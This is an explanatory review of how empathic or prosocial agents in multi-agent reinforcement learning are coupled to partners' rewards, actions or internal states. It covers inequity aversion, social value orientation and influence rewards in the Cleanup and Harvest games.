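# Which signal an empathic agent is coupled to: rewards, actions or inferred internal states

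## Signals, rewards and the difference between observing and coupling

In artificial intelligence, an empathic agent is a program or robot whose reward depends partly on how another agent is faring. Most work on such agents is in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It also draws on the psychology of empathy and on behavioural economics research into how people weigh others' payoffs. Agents that pursue only their own reward tend to deplete shared resources and leave shared chores undone, so a designer who wants them to help one another has to give them an incentive to do so.

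That reason can depend on the reward the other agent receives, on what it does, or on its internal state, such as its energy level. These do not always match, since an agent can eat without being hungry or be hungry without showing it. The helper is the agent whose motivation is under study, and the partner is the agent it may help.

### The helper's reward

A reinforcement learner finds its environment in some state. It sees all or part of that state, picks an action and receives a number, the reward; the environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that takes it from what it sees to what it does, usually as a set of probabilities over the possible actions. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the expected sum of future rewards goes up, with later rewards counting for less:

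r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

Extrinsic reward comes from the environment, for instance 1 for each apple the agent eats. Intrinsic reward is a term that the designer builds into the agent and adds to the extrinsic reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues pointed out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, including those that food triggers, and they found no computational feature that sharply separates the two kinds. The distinction is still useful for artificial agents because it separates the game's own score from whatever the designer added.

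A prosocial design then has this general form:

u = r + w · F(x)

Here u is the total reward the helper learns from, r is its own reward, x is a signal about the partner, F is a function that turns the signal into a number, and w is a weight. The helper is selfish when w = 0.

In the simplest version, x is the partner's reward and F leaves it unchanged. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) used this version in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, and Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2026) added a preference for equal rewards to it in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the sum but replaced the partner's reward with a measure of how much the helper's action changes what the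 partner is likely to do. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses the partner's distance from a healthy energy level as the signal.

The designs share a structure and differ mainly in the signal x, but the function F also matters. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses the same signal as Peysakhovich and Lerer, the other agents' rewards, but its F penalises gaps between agents' rewards. A helper penalised for being behind can close the gap by lowering a richer partner's reward.

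Schemes in which one agent gives part of its reward to another do not fit this form. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), such transfers change the recipient's extrinsic reward and do not require the giver to have any preference beyond self-interest.

### From need to reward

We can place the possible signals along one chain of events. Suppose the partner is an animal-like forager whose energy has dropped. This low energy is its need. The need shows in some outward expression, the partner acts to meet it, and the action brings a reward.

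| Link | With a foraging partner | What an outside observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Energy well below the healthy level | Nothing directly |
| Expression | A droop, a cry, a change of colour | The display, but not the state behind it |
| Action | It walks to a tree and eats | The movement and the missing apple, if they are in view |
| Reward | The number its learning process receives | Nothing directly |

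Both ends of the chain lie inside the partner, and the middle is only partly visible. Yoshida and Man model expression as five numbers that a fixed, randomly initialised neural network computes from the agent's energy. An observer can read these numbers but has to invert the network to recover the energy level. Actions are easier to read, but in the experiments of Hughes and colleagues each agent sees only a window of 15 by 15 cells and can't see what a partner does outside it.

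Engineers can easily forget that reward is hidden, because in a simulation it is just another variable. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) call reward an agent's private signal of how good an experience was, and note that people do not see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. But an observer can sometimes infer it. If a game gives every player a reward of 1 per apple, anyone who sees a player take an apple knows that player's reward. Mohamed and colleagues build on this with a helper agent that learns how much reward it would get from an event, then applies that estimate when it sees the event happen to others. The estimate matches the partner's reward only if both agents have the same reward rule.

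### Observing and coupling

Two flatmates, Anna and Ben, heat their rooms with separate electric heaters on separate meters. If Anna can read Ben's meter, she observes him. She may well make use of it: a high reading means that Ben is home, so she puts off her phone call. But the reading gives her no reason to shut the window he left open, because the cost is his. Now let them split the bill. Anna has a reason to shut Ben's window, and she has it even if she cannot see his meter at all. (Without the meter she will probably shut a few windows that were doing no harm.)

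A helper observes its partner when a signal about the partner is an input to the helper's policy. It is coupled to the partner when that signal enters what the helper is trained or built to optimise. Either can occur without the other, so there are four combinations, and Yoshida and Man tested all of them. They call observing "cognitive empathy" and coupling "affective empathy", and they report that only coupling produced helping. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) sets out the same four combinations for a much smaller, hand-built agent, based on whether the agent has access to the partner's state and whether that state feeds into the agent's self-regulation.

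Observing is still useful. A selfish agent does better if it can predict its neighbours, and sometimes the group gains too. Jaques and colleagues found this with agents that could see others' actions but earned nothing for influencing them.

Mohamed and colleagues use "cognitive" for estimating how another is doing and "motivational" for caring about the answer. Yoshida and Man also call a helper "cognitive", but in their main experiments it estimates nothing, because the software gives it the partner's true energy level. How a helper gets a signal is separate from what it does with that signal.

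Coupling can also occur outside the reward. In one variant, Mohamed and colleagues leave the helper's reward unchanged and instead alter how strongly training reinforces each action, giving credit to actions that coincide with others doing better than expected. They concede that this does not maximise any fixed objective. The partner's outcomes still shape what the helper learns, so the method counts as coupling.

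Sanyal's agent plans ahead without any reward for the partner's welfare. Its planner scores only the agent's own predicted internal state, but that state includes a coupled distress,

d = d_self + λ · d_other,

where each d is a shortfall from the healthy energy level and λ is the strength of the coupling. Sanyal contrasts this with adding a separate partner-welfare term to the planner's objective. As engineering the contrast is real: an experimenter can cut the coupling channel and leave the planner untouched. As mathematics it looks thinner. One of the four quantities in the planner's score is the coupled distress itself, with a weight of −0.4, so the partner's shortfall lowers the score directly by 0.4λ times its size. The other quantities pass through further steps, and there the two constructions do differ.

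An agent has privileged access when it receives information about another agent that a simulator can supply but an outside observer could not obtain. All the main designs relied on such access in their basic versions. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see a running total of every other player's recent rewards. Jaques and colleagues, in their first experiment, computed influence from the partner's own policy network. Yoshida and Man took the partner's energy directly from the simulation engine. Mohamed and colleagues object that success with such a signal does not show whether cooperation can be learned without it. Their objection is to designs that read others' rewards, but it applies equally to those that read another agent's energy level or policy.

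### Drive and set point

A helper that responds to need requires need as a number, and homeostatic reinforcement learning supplies one. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and similar variables within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give each such variable a set point, the value the animal regulates towards, and define drive as the distance of the whole internal state from its set points. With internal variables h_i and set points h_i*, the drive is

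D = (Σ |h_i* − h_i|ⁿ)^(1/m),

which is ordinary straight-line distance when n = m = 2. Reward is the fall in drive that an outcome brings about. Yoshida and Man write it with a scaling constant β:

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

In their grid world, an agent has one internal variable, its energy, with a set point of 0. Drive is the square of the energy level, and the reward is the reduction in drive multiplied by β = 100. A meal adds 0.1 to the energy level. Ignoring the small amount of energy each step burns, an agent at −0.5 that eats moves to −0.4 and earns 100 × (0.25 − 0.16) = 9. The same meal earns 1 for an agent at −0.1 and −1 for an agent already at the set point, because eating then pushes its energy away from that point. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) describe this consequence in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. An onlooker who sees an agent eat therefore observes the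 action but learns very little about the reward.

To couple the agents, Yoshida and Man replace the helper's drive with D_helper + w · D_partner, where w is 0.5. If the helper is at −0.1 with one meal and its partner is at −0.5, eating gives the helper a reward of 1, while passing the meal on gives it half of 9, or 4.5. If both are at −0.5, eating gives 9 and passing the meal on gives 4.5. At this weight, immediate rewards therefore favour helping the partner when it is much needier than the helper, but not when they are equally needy. A trained agent also weighs later rewards.

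When the partner's reward comes only from reducing its drive, half the fall in its drive equals half its reward, so a helper coupled to the partner's need receives the same reward as one coupled to the partner's reward. The two designs differ when the partner is rewarded for something other than meeting its needs, or when the helper can access only one of the two signals.

This scheme needs discounting. Without it, the rewards along any path add up to β times the drop in drive from start to end, because the intermediate terms cancel. An agent could then starve for most of its life without losing any reward, provided it ate at the end. The same cancellation would give a coupled helper as much reward for feeding its partner late as for feeding it early. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when the discount factor γ is below 1, the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes discounted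 deviations from the set point.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the evidence on coupling to rewards and actions comes from two video-game-like worlds described in full by Hughes and colleagues. Both are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Their formal definition is slightly wider. An agent must get a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it cooperates among defectors. Defecting must also give a higher payoff than cooperating, either when few others cooperate (which they call fear) or when many do (greed). To check that the games qualify, they changed the rules to force some agents to cooperate or defect, and compared the payoffs.

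In Cleanup, five agents share a map with an apple field and, away from it, a river. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. As waste builds up in the river, apple growth slows in proportion, and it stops when waste covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts with the river already past that point, so no apples grow until an agent leaves the field to clean. Agents get no reward for cleaning, but the clean river is a public good that benefits everyone in the field, including those who never clean.

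Harvest has apples but no river. The chance that an apple grows back in an empty cell depends on how many apples remain within two steps of it: 5% per time step with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. A patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. The apples are a commons. Each agent gains by picking fast, but the group gains if everyone cooperates by leaving some apples unpicked.

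In both games, agents can also fine each other with a beam that subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Fines can discourage defection, but they can also wipe out most of the group's reward.

The usual score is the collective return, which is the sum or average of all agents' rewards. It does not show which agents did the cleaning. Scores are also hard to compare across studies because the games vary. For example, Mohamed and colleagues use seven agents in their version of Harvest, and in their main experiments every agent sees the whole map.

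A more serious limit for comparing designs is that agents in these games have no needs. Every apple gives a reward of 1, however many an agent has already eaten, and agents have no energy level that could run low or be visible to others. Yoshida and Man ran their tests in small food-sharing worlds with two agents and measured success by how long both stayed alive. A higher score with one kind of signal in Cleanup therefore can't be ranked against longer survival with another kind in a food-sharing world.

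## Coupling to other agents' rewards

A helper coupled to a partner's reward is rewarded whenever the partner is. The partner learns by maximising its reward, so a helper that raises that reward gives the partner what it is trained to seek. The helper also has nothing to infer, because the reward is already a number, on one scale for everything the partner does. A drooping posture, by contrast, could mean hunger or a damaged joint.

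Rewards also provide an early signal. In Harvest, an agent that picks every apple in a patch leaves the group with fewer apples for the rest of the episode, but this loss comes so late that a learner struggles to trace it back to the picking. The extra apples raise the agent's reward immediately, so a penalty for unequal rewards takes effect while the patch still has apples. Hughes and colleagues therefore describe such a penalty as an "early warning system".

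The design does not account for how badly the partner needed what it got, and it works only if the helper can see the partner's reward. Even where neither limitation matters, a designer still has to choose the function that turns others' rewards into a motive, and different choices lead to very different behaviour.

### Adding the partner's reward

The simplest function is a weighted average:

u = (1 − w) · r_own + w · r_partner

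At w = 0.5 the helper weights both rewards equally, and at w = 1 it ignores its own. If both agents use w = 0.5, they have the same objective and no conflict of interest, although they may still fail to coordinate.

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer) studies this function in the Stag Hunt, a game about trust. Each of two players either hunts a stag or forages for mushrooms. Foraging pays 1 whatever the other player does. Hunting pays 2 each if both hunt, but a lone hunter gets gored, which pays −2 in this example. A selfish player hunts only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to hunt. At w = 0.5 the threshold drops to 37.5%, because half of a lone hunter's loss now counts against the player who foraged.

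They proved that if even one of the two players is prosocial enough, learning ends with both hunting, unless their starting beliefs are extreme. In simulations, one prosocial player did almost as well as two. The prosocial player's own payoff also went up, so a designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent may still want to make it prosocial.

It was harder to get larger groups to coordinate. In a five-agent star network, where the other four agents played only with the one in the middle, making the middle agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five would hunt. When everyone played with everyone, one prosocial agent had little effect. In a third game, each of the five agents chose an effort level and received a return set by the lowest effort in the group, minus a deduction for its own effort. Coordination stayed poor in this game even when all five were prosocial.

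The Stag Hunt is also an easy test, since nobody gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Peysakhovich and Lerer accept that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in games where such a gain exists, such as Cleanup. They add that shared rewards make learning noisier, because most of what happens to others has little to do with what the prosocial agent just did. Hughes and colleagues make a similar objection to training every agent on the group's total reward, and note that the problem grows with group size.

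### Penalising unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues took their function from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games give money away or pay to punish others. For agent i in a group of N, the Fehr–Schmidt utility is

U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents j. The first penalty applies when others earn more than agent i, and α sets its size. The second applies when agent i earns more than others, and β sets its size. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt.

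Their best results came at α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents earns 10 and the other four earn 2 each. The rich agent leads each poor agent by 8, so its utility is 10 − (0.05/4) × 32 = 9.6. Each poor agent trails the rich agent by 8, so its utility is 2 − (5/4) × 8 = −8.

Suppose one of the poor agents now fines the rich one. As usual, the fining agent loses 1 and its target loses 50, which leaves them with 1 and −40, while the other three still have 2 each. The fining agent's utility rises from −8 to about −3.3, although it is poorer than before and the group's total has fallen from 18 to −33. An envious agent will therefore impose the fine for an immediate gain, whereas a selfish agent would not, because it would only lose 1. If defectors learn to avoid the fines, the whole group may benefit.

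Fehr and Schmidt wrote their formula for games with a single payoff per player. In Cleanup and Harvest, rewards come at different moments, so two agents that took turns eating would look unequal at nearly every step despite being equally well off. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards. Each agent has a running total that fades over time,

e_j(t) = γλ · e_j(t−1) + r_j(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ a setting that controls how fast old rewards fade. The helper's own reward stays as it is, and e replaces r inside the two penalties.

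Smoothing also explains how a guilt weight as small as 0.05 can change behaviour. An apple stays in the running total for many steps, and a leading agent pays for it at each one. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used a similar total that keeps 97.5% of its value per step. At that rate one apple adds 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + … = 40 over time. An agent that stays ahead of everyone then pays 0.05 × 40 = 2 in guilt for an apple that earned it 1. (Discounting the later penalties at γ = 0.99 brings this down to about 1.4.)

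### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in both games, and selfish agents failed in each. In Cleanup, groups of guilty agents earned a large collective return, with two of the five consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. Envy did not help there, because fines can make free-riding less attractive but don't directly make cleaning more attractive. Cleaning relieves guilt because it grows apples for others to eat, which narrows the gap between the leader and the rest.

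In Harvest the results were reversed. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones, while envy improved results much more, even when only one agent in five was envious. The envious agent fined the others for taking too much, and they learned to pick more slowly.

When the penalties were delayed to test whether timing mattered, guilt stopped helping in Cleanup and envy stopped helping in Harvest. This is good evidence for the "early warning" argument, since the agents still received the penalties and the delay removed only their link to the act.

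Their theoretical argument shows why the effect of guilt depends on other agents cooperating. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d, a cooperator earns a smaller amount c, and a share s of the group cooperates. A guilty defector earns more than the cooperators but no one else, so its penalty is k · s · (d − c), where k is the strength of its guilt. Cooperating gives a higher net reward once k · s is greater than 1. If nobody else cooperates, the penalty is zero, and a guilty agent has no more reason to cooperate than a selfish one. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation only if several agents start cooperating early in training, which Hughes and colleagues say happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

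They concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since cooperation worked only when the group consisted of guilty agents. A selfish agent in such a group can eat the apples that the others' cleaning produces, and guilt gives the others no reason to stop it. Envy protects against this, but in Harvest the fines used up a huge part of what the group had gained by leaving apples to regrow.

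The same motives appear in three small two-player games without the ecology. The players sit in separate rooms with apples and can affect each other only through a button. Guilty agents pressed a button that sent their own uneaten apples to the other room, which could only lower their own reward. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, though they gained nothing by it. Both kinds of agent are coupled to the other player's reward, but only the guilty agents behave like helpers.

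Envy did worse in a recent retest. Mohamed and colleagues gave seven agents in Harvest the same inequity-averse reward, and the group's mean return was −1,935, roughly what a group that ate nothing would lose from 38 successful fines. Agents either almost stopped picking or fired at one another. The setting differed from that of Hughes and colleagues in group size, field of view and learning algorithm, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that envy can lead to either deterrence or a feud, depending on details that a designer may not control.

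Mohamed and colleagues also found a weakness in the argument from timing. An agent that has just eaten seems much better off than a partner cleaning the river, even though the partner will soon have apples to eat too, because a comparison of recent rewards misses the later value of cleaning. When the researchers set a strong penalty for being ahead, agents with access to true rewards stopped eating and the group harvested nothing. Inequity-averse agents in the same game produced more apples when they estimated one another's rewards and also counted each agent's prospects, and the poorest of them earned more than twice as much.

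### Total reward and who receives it

Adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own, with no penalty for inequality, can raise the group's total and still leave one agent with nothing. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents that each gained from the others' average reward. The group ate 1,530 apples, the most of any group compared. The richest agent ate a third of them and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Because each agent benefited when the others ate, those that cleaned had no reason to stop, and those that ate had little reason to help clean the river.

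A designer can instead set a target for how rewards should be split. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, did this with social value orientation, a measure from social psychology of how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. They express the split as an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

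and penalise the agent for missing its target:

u = r − w · |θ_target − θ|

A target of 0° means the agent wants all the reward for itself, 45° means it wants equal shares, and 90° means it wants everything to go to the others. In the earlier example with rewards of 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the rich agent is at about 11° and each poor one at about 63°. Multiplying all five rewards by a hundred would leave these angles unchanged, so the penalty depends only on the ratio, unlike the Fehr–Schmidt penalties, which grow with the size of the gap.

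McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches. All agents had the same target in some populations, while targets varied around a mean in others. The equality score is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent gets everything.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
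|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents that aimed for equal shares did not learn to clean. Five agents with no apples are already equal, and any agent that leaves for the river or eats first upsets that equality. The all-altruist populations collected much more reward in total but divided it very unequally. Every agent aimed for the others to have the reward, but some still had to eat the apples. Most agents ended up supporting the group, while a few specialised in collecting apples, even though this went against their own targets.

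McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity solves this problem. Varied populations had a higher median return, 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence supports. They trained no population with every agent at 75°, so the best result in Cleanup may be due as much to a target just short of pure altruism as to the variation around it. At 45°, the only mean at which they trained both varied and uniform populations, the varied ones did only slightly better in total, and in Cleanup both earned almost nothing.

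The targets did affect individual behaviour within a varied population. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and set off for the river while there were still apples in view. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to leave the last apple on a patch and kept further away from others, which spread the picking across patches.

### Evolving the preference

Wang and colleagues evolved the reward function instead of choosing it and tuning its weights by hand, as the earlier designers had. Their agents had a small reward network with two hidden units, which took in every agent's smoothed reward and produced an intrinsic reward. The agents learned their policies in the usual way within episodes, and over a longer timescale the best-scoring networks spread through the population with small mutations.

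The result depended on whose return evolution selected for. When each agent had its own reward network and evolution selected networks by that agent's own return, the networks evolved to be selfish. With random partners, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a reward network, whose return was about 0. In Harvest, they improved only moderately on a baseline of about 400 apples.

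Two changes produced cooperation. The first matched partners by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cleaners played with cleaners. This worked only when the agents also had reward networks; matching alone left them at the baseline. The second gave all five agents in an episode the same reward network and selected these networks on the group's total return, while still selecting policies on individual return. Even with random partners, agents with shared networks performed as well as agents with the hand-tuned inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

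The networks also evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units ended up with almost no weight, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that finding other agents' rewards rewarding was enough. In Harvest, both units had large weights of opposite sign, which they interpret as a more complex preference that also guards against others taking too much. This fits the split between guilt and envy, though inferring motives from a few weights is partly guesswork. The right function of others' rewards therefore depends on the game, which is awkward for a designer because an agent may not know which game it is in.

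Wang and colleagues also tried replacing past rewards with each agent's estimate of its future rewards. That version was less stable and generally did worse, probably because the estimates are poor early in training. Recent rewards are accurate from the first step, although they do not reflect upcoming events.

### Agents with different reward scales

All these comparisons assume that a reward of 1 means the same for every agent. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) show what happens when it does not, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence.

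| Choices | Years in prison (first, second) | Gap | Rescaled outcome (first, second) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0 |
| Only the first cooperates | 3, 5 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 0, 8 | 8 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |

When outcomes are compared in years of prison, the most equal one is where the second prisoner betrays a cooperating partner, so an inequity-averse second prisoner has an extra reason to defect. Demir and colleagues correct this by rescaling each agent's outcomes from 0 for its worst to 1 for its best. Mutual cooperation then gives both prisoners the same score, unlike betrayal.

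In longer games they apply the same idea to the smoothed rewards,

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min),

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values the agent has had so far. They make two further changes. Each agent gets its own multiplier on the social penalty, so that those with more power over the environment face a stricter standard. And instead of reading everyone's rewards at all times, an agent learns how others are doing from the agents in its view, which pass on what they last knew about those out of view.

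They tested the package in two games. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent normally earns 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In the unequal version, one agent earned 1.5 per coin and lost 3 when the other took a coin of its colour, while the second agent earned 0.5 and lost 1. In Harvest, five of the ten agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5, and a hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps instead of reducing its reward. Each result combines ten training runs.

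In Harvest, low earners with ordinary inequity aversion could not catch up, received heavy penalties for being behind, and stopped moving, leaving the apples to the high earners. Agents with a 45° target for social value orientation earned more and knocked each other out less, but their penalty gave the low earners a reason to attack, since removing a richer agent narrows the gap. Low and high earners fired equally often, yet the high earners spent more time out of the game, which suggests that the low earners were aiming at them. With the corrected penalties, this targeting disappeared and both types picked more sustainably. In Coins, the corrected inequity-averse agents learned to take only their own colour faster than agents with the original penalty.

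Unequal power caused a similar problem. When half the agents in Harvest had a wider beam, ordinary inequity aversion raised returns but widened the gap between the two types of agent. The corrected version closed that gap.

Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together, so it is hard to tell how much the rescaling contributed. In the unequal version of Coins, they multiplied the corrected inequity-averse agents' social weights by large factors, 12 for the high earner and 4 for the low earner. They chose these values by hand and suggest that agents might learn them instead.

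Rescaling has another problem, because each agent's range comes from its own history. An agent that has only ever found a few apples reaches the top of its scale with a few apples, so a helper comparing rescaled rewards will see it as doing perfectly well. The helper can therefore mistake a victim for a naturally low earner, the reverse of the mistake it makes when comparing raw rewards. It can't tell the two apart from reward histories alone, since both may have received the same rewards.

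## Coupling to other agents' actions and options

A helper that compares rewards has to know its partner's reward, which is hidden outside a simulator. The partner's actions are often visible. In Cleanup, for example, any agent near the river can see who is cleaning it. An agent that learns from others' actions can ignore their rewards, so differences in reward scale don't affect it. Companies could also train such agents separately. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Each car can still see how the others drive.

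Unlike a reward, an action has no positive or negative sign, so a designer has to choose whether to reward following a rule, changing what the partner does, or widening the partner's options.

### Rules about actions

Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it follows a rule or duty, and consequentialist ethics judges it by its outcome. According to *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), much of the work on moral agents builds on such classical theories. In Harvest, a deontological reward might penalize an agent by 1 whenever it takes the last apple in a patch. A consequentialist reward might add up everything the group has eaten, which requires knowing the others' rewards.

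A rule that penalises certain acts needs less information, and it applies the penalty as soon as the agent acts. But someone has to know in advance which acts are wrong. Jaques and colleagues describe an earlier design by Yu and colleagues, in which agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma received an "emotional" reward based on how cooperative their neighbours seemed. They object that this works only where each action is clearly cooperative or uncooperative. In Cleanup, an agent walking away from the river may be shirking, or may have just finished a long stretch of cleaning. A rule can also continue to apply when it no longer serves its purpose. In the last few steps of a Harvest episode, sparing the last apple helps nobody, but the rule still forbids taking it.

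A rule about the helper's own conduct counts as coupling only if it refers to the partner, as "never defect against someone who has just cooperated" does.

### The influence reward

Jaques and colleagues avoid labelling actions. Their helper earns a reward whenever its own action changes what the partner is likely to do next:

u = α · e + β · c

Here e is the helper's extrinsic reward, c is its influence on the partner, and α and β are weights. Calculating the helper's influence at a given moment takes four steps.

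1. The helper acts, and the partner's policy gives a probability for each of the partner's possible responses.
2. The helper imagines the other actions it could have taken and works out the partner's response to each, keeping everything else the same, including the partner's memory.
3. It averages these responses, weighting each by how likely the helper was to take the action in question. The average describes how the partner would behave if it paid no attention to the helper.
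4. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the partner's response to the real action and the average response.

In symbols, if a is the helper's action and b runs over the partner's possible responses,

c = Σ p(b|a) · ln [ p(b|a) / p(b) ],

where p(b) is the average from step 3. With several partners, the helper adds up its influence on each.

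Suppose the helper can walk to the apple field or stand still, and does each half the time. The partner can also go to the field or keep cleaning. It goes with probability 0.9 if the helper walks and 0.3 if the helper stands still, which averages to 0.6. When the helper walks, its reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. When it stands still, its reward is about 0.18. If the partner ignored the helper, both rewards would be zero.

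The reward also depends on how often the helper walks. If it walks only a fifth of the time, the partner's average response drops to 0.42, and walking now earns 0.51 while standing still earns 0.03. A helper that always walks earns nothing, because the partner's average response is then the same as its response to walking. Averaged over the helper's actions, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. The helper therefore does best when it varies its actions in ways that change what its partner does.

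One of the trained agents did this. In a Cleanup run where only one agent had the influence reward, the other four kept wandering while they waited for apples. The influencer moved only when it was after an apple. When it set off towards an apple that another agent couldn't see, that agent could infer that the apple was there. When it stood still, an agent at the river could infer that nothing had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees. They found the example by looking through high-scoring runs, so it shows that the reward can produce this behaviour but gives little evidence of how often it does.

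They also built a small test in which the helper can let its partner out of a box or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps. But the helper had no way to hurt its partner, so a kind agent would have behaved the same as a merely meddlesome one.

### Three experiments and a learned model

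In the main experiments, Jaques and colleagues put five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. They searched for the best settings for each kind of agent, then trained that kind five times from different random seeds. The table gives the final collective reward and the best earlier result, which Hughes and colleagues got with inequity-averse agents.

| Agents | Information about others used in the reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
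|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | Their rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | Their policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | Their policies | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model | Their past actions | 392 | 588 |

In the first experiment, the influencers acted before the other agents at each step and read the others' policy networks directly. The best setting used one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. The experiment compared the influencers with selfish agents and with agents that could see everyone's actions but earned nothing for influence. The second group scored lower than the influencers in both games. In Cleanup, the best setting also rewarded agents for being influenced, which may have contributed to the gain.

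The second experiment gave the agents a separate channel for messages and applied the influence reward only to the part of the network that chose what to send. In Cleanup, this worked best when that part received no extrinsic reward.

In both experiments the helper had privileged access to its partner's policy, so neither shows that an agent can learn socially from actions alone. The third experiment removed that access and gave each agent an extra network that learned to predict the others' next actions from their previous ones and from what the agent itself could see. The network could learn without the access because every step showed whether its last prediction was right. The agent used this network to predict how its imagined actions would change what the others did, and rewarded itself according to the predicted changes. The reward would be noisy if predictions were poor, so it counted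 only partners within view, which may also have encouraged agents to stay close together.

Jaques and colleagues present these agents as beating the previous best scores in both games without seeing anyone's reward. Their table supports this only for Cleanup, where the learned-model agents scored 392 against the previous best of 275. In Harvest they scored 588 against 750, and only the versions that read other agents' policies beat 750. The learned-model agents also had some help from the simulator, which gave each of them the latest actions of all the others, even those out of sight.

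Harvest scores can be misleading because the group's total goes up if one agent never learns to pick apples, which leaves the rest with less competition. Jaques and colleagues therefore discarded any run in which this happened. They also report the total multiplied by a measure of equality, and the influence agents still scored higher than the selfish ones.

They also trained agents to maximise a mix of their own and the group's reward. These agents split the reward as unevenly as the agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained on others' rewards. In Cleanup, every solution that scored above 20 left at least one agent with a reward of zero or less.

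### Reruns by a rival group

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reran the influence reward as a baseline for their method. In Cleanup, influence agents scored 554, compared with 484 for selfish agents and 432 for inequity-averse ones, averaged over 13 runs of each. In a four-agent Harvest with five runs, influence agents scored 476 and selfish agents scored 622. When they switched to a different learning algorithm in Harvest, all the methods did about equally well. They cite Heemskerk's 2020 master's thesis, which found the same for selfish and influence agents.

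The researchers who ran these reruns were promoting a competing method, and they did not tune the settings, whereas Jaques and colleagues had tuned theirs at length. That could explain the poor results in Harvest, but the selfish agents' scores are harder to explain this way. In Cleanup, selfish agents earned 89 in the original study and 484 in the rerun, which used a different learning algorithm. Other training conditions also differed, but the gap is much larger than the 70 points that the influence reward added in the rerun. The influence reward may have helped in 2018 at least partly because it made up for a weak learning algorithm.

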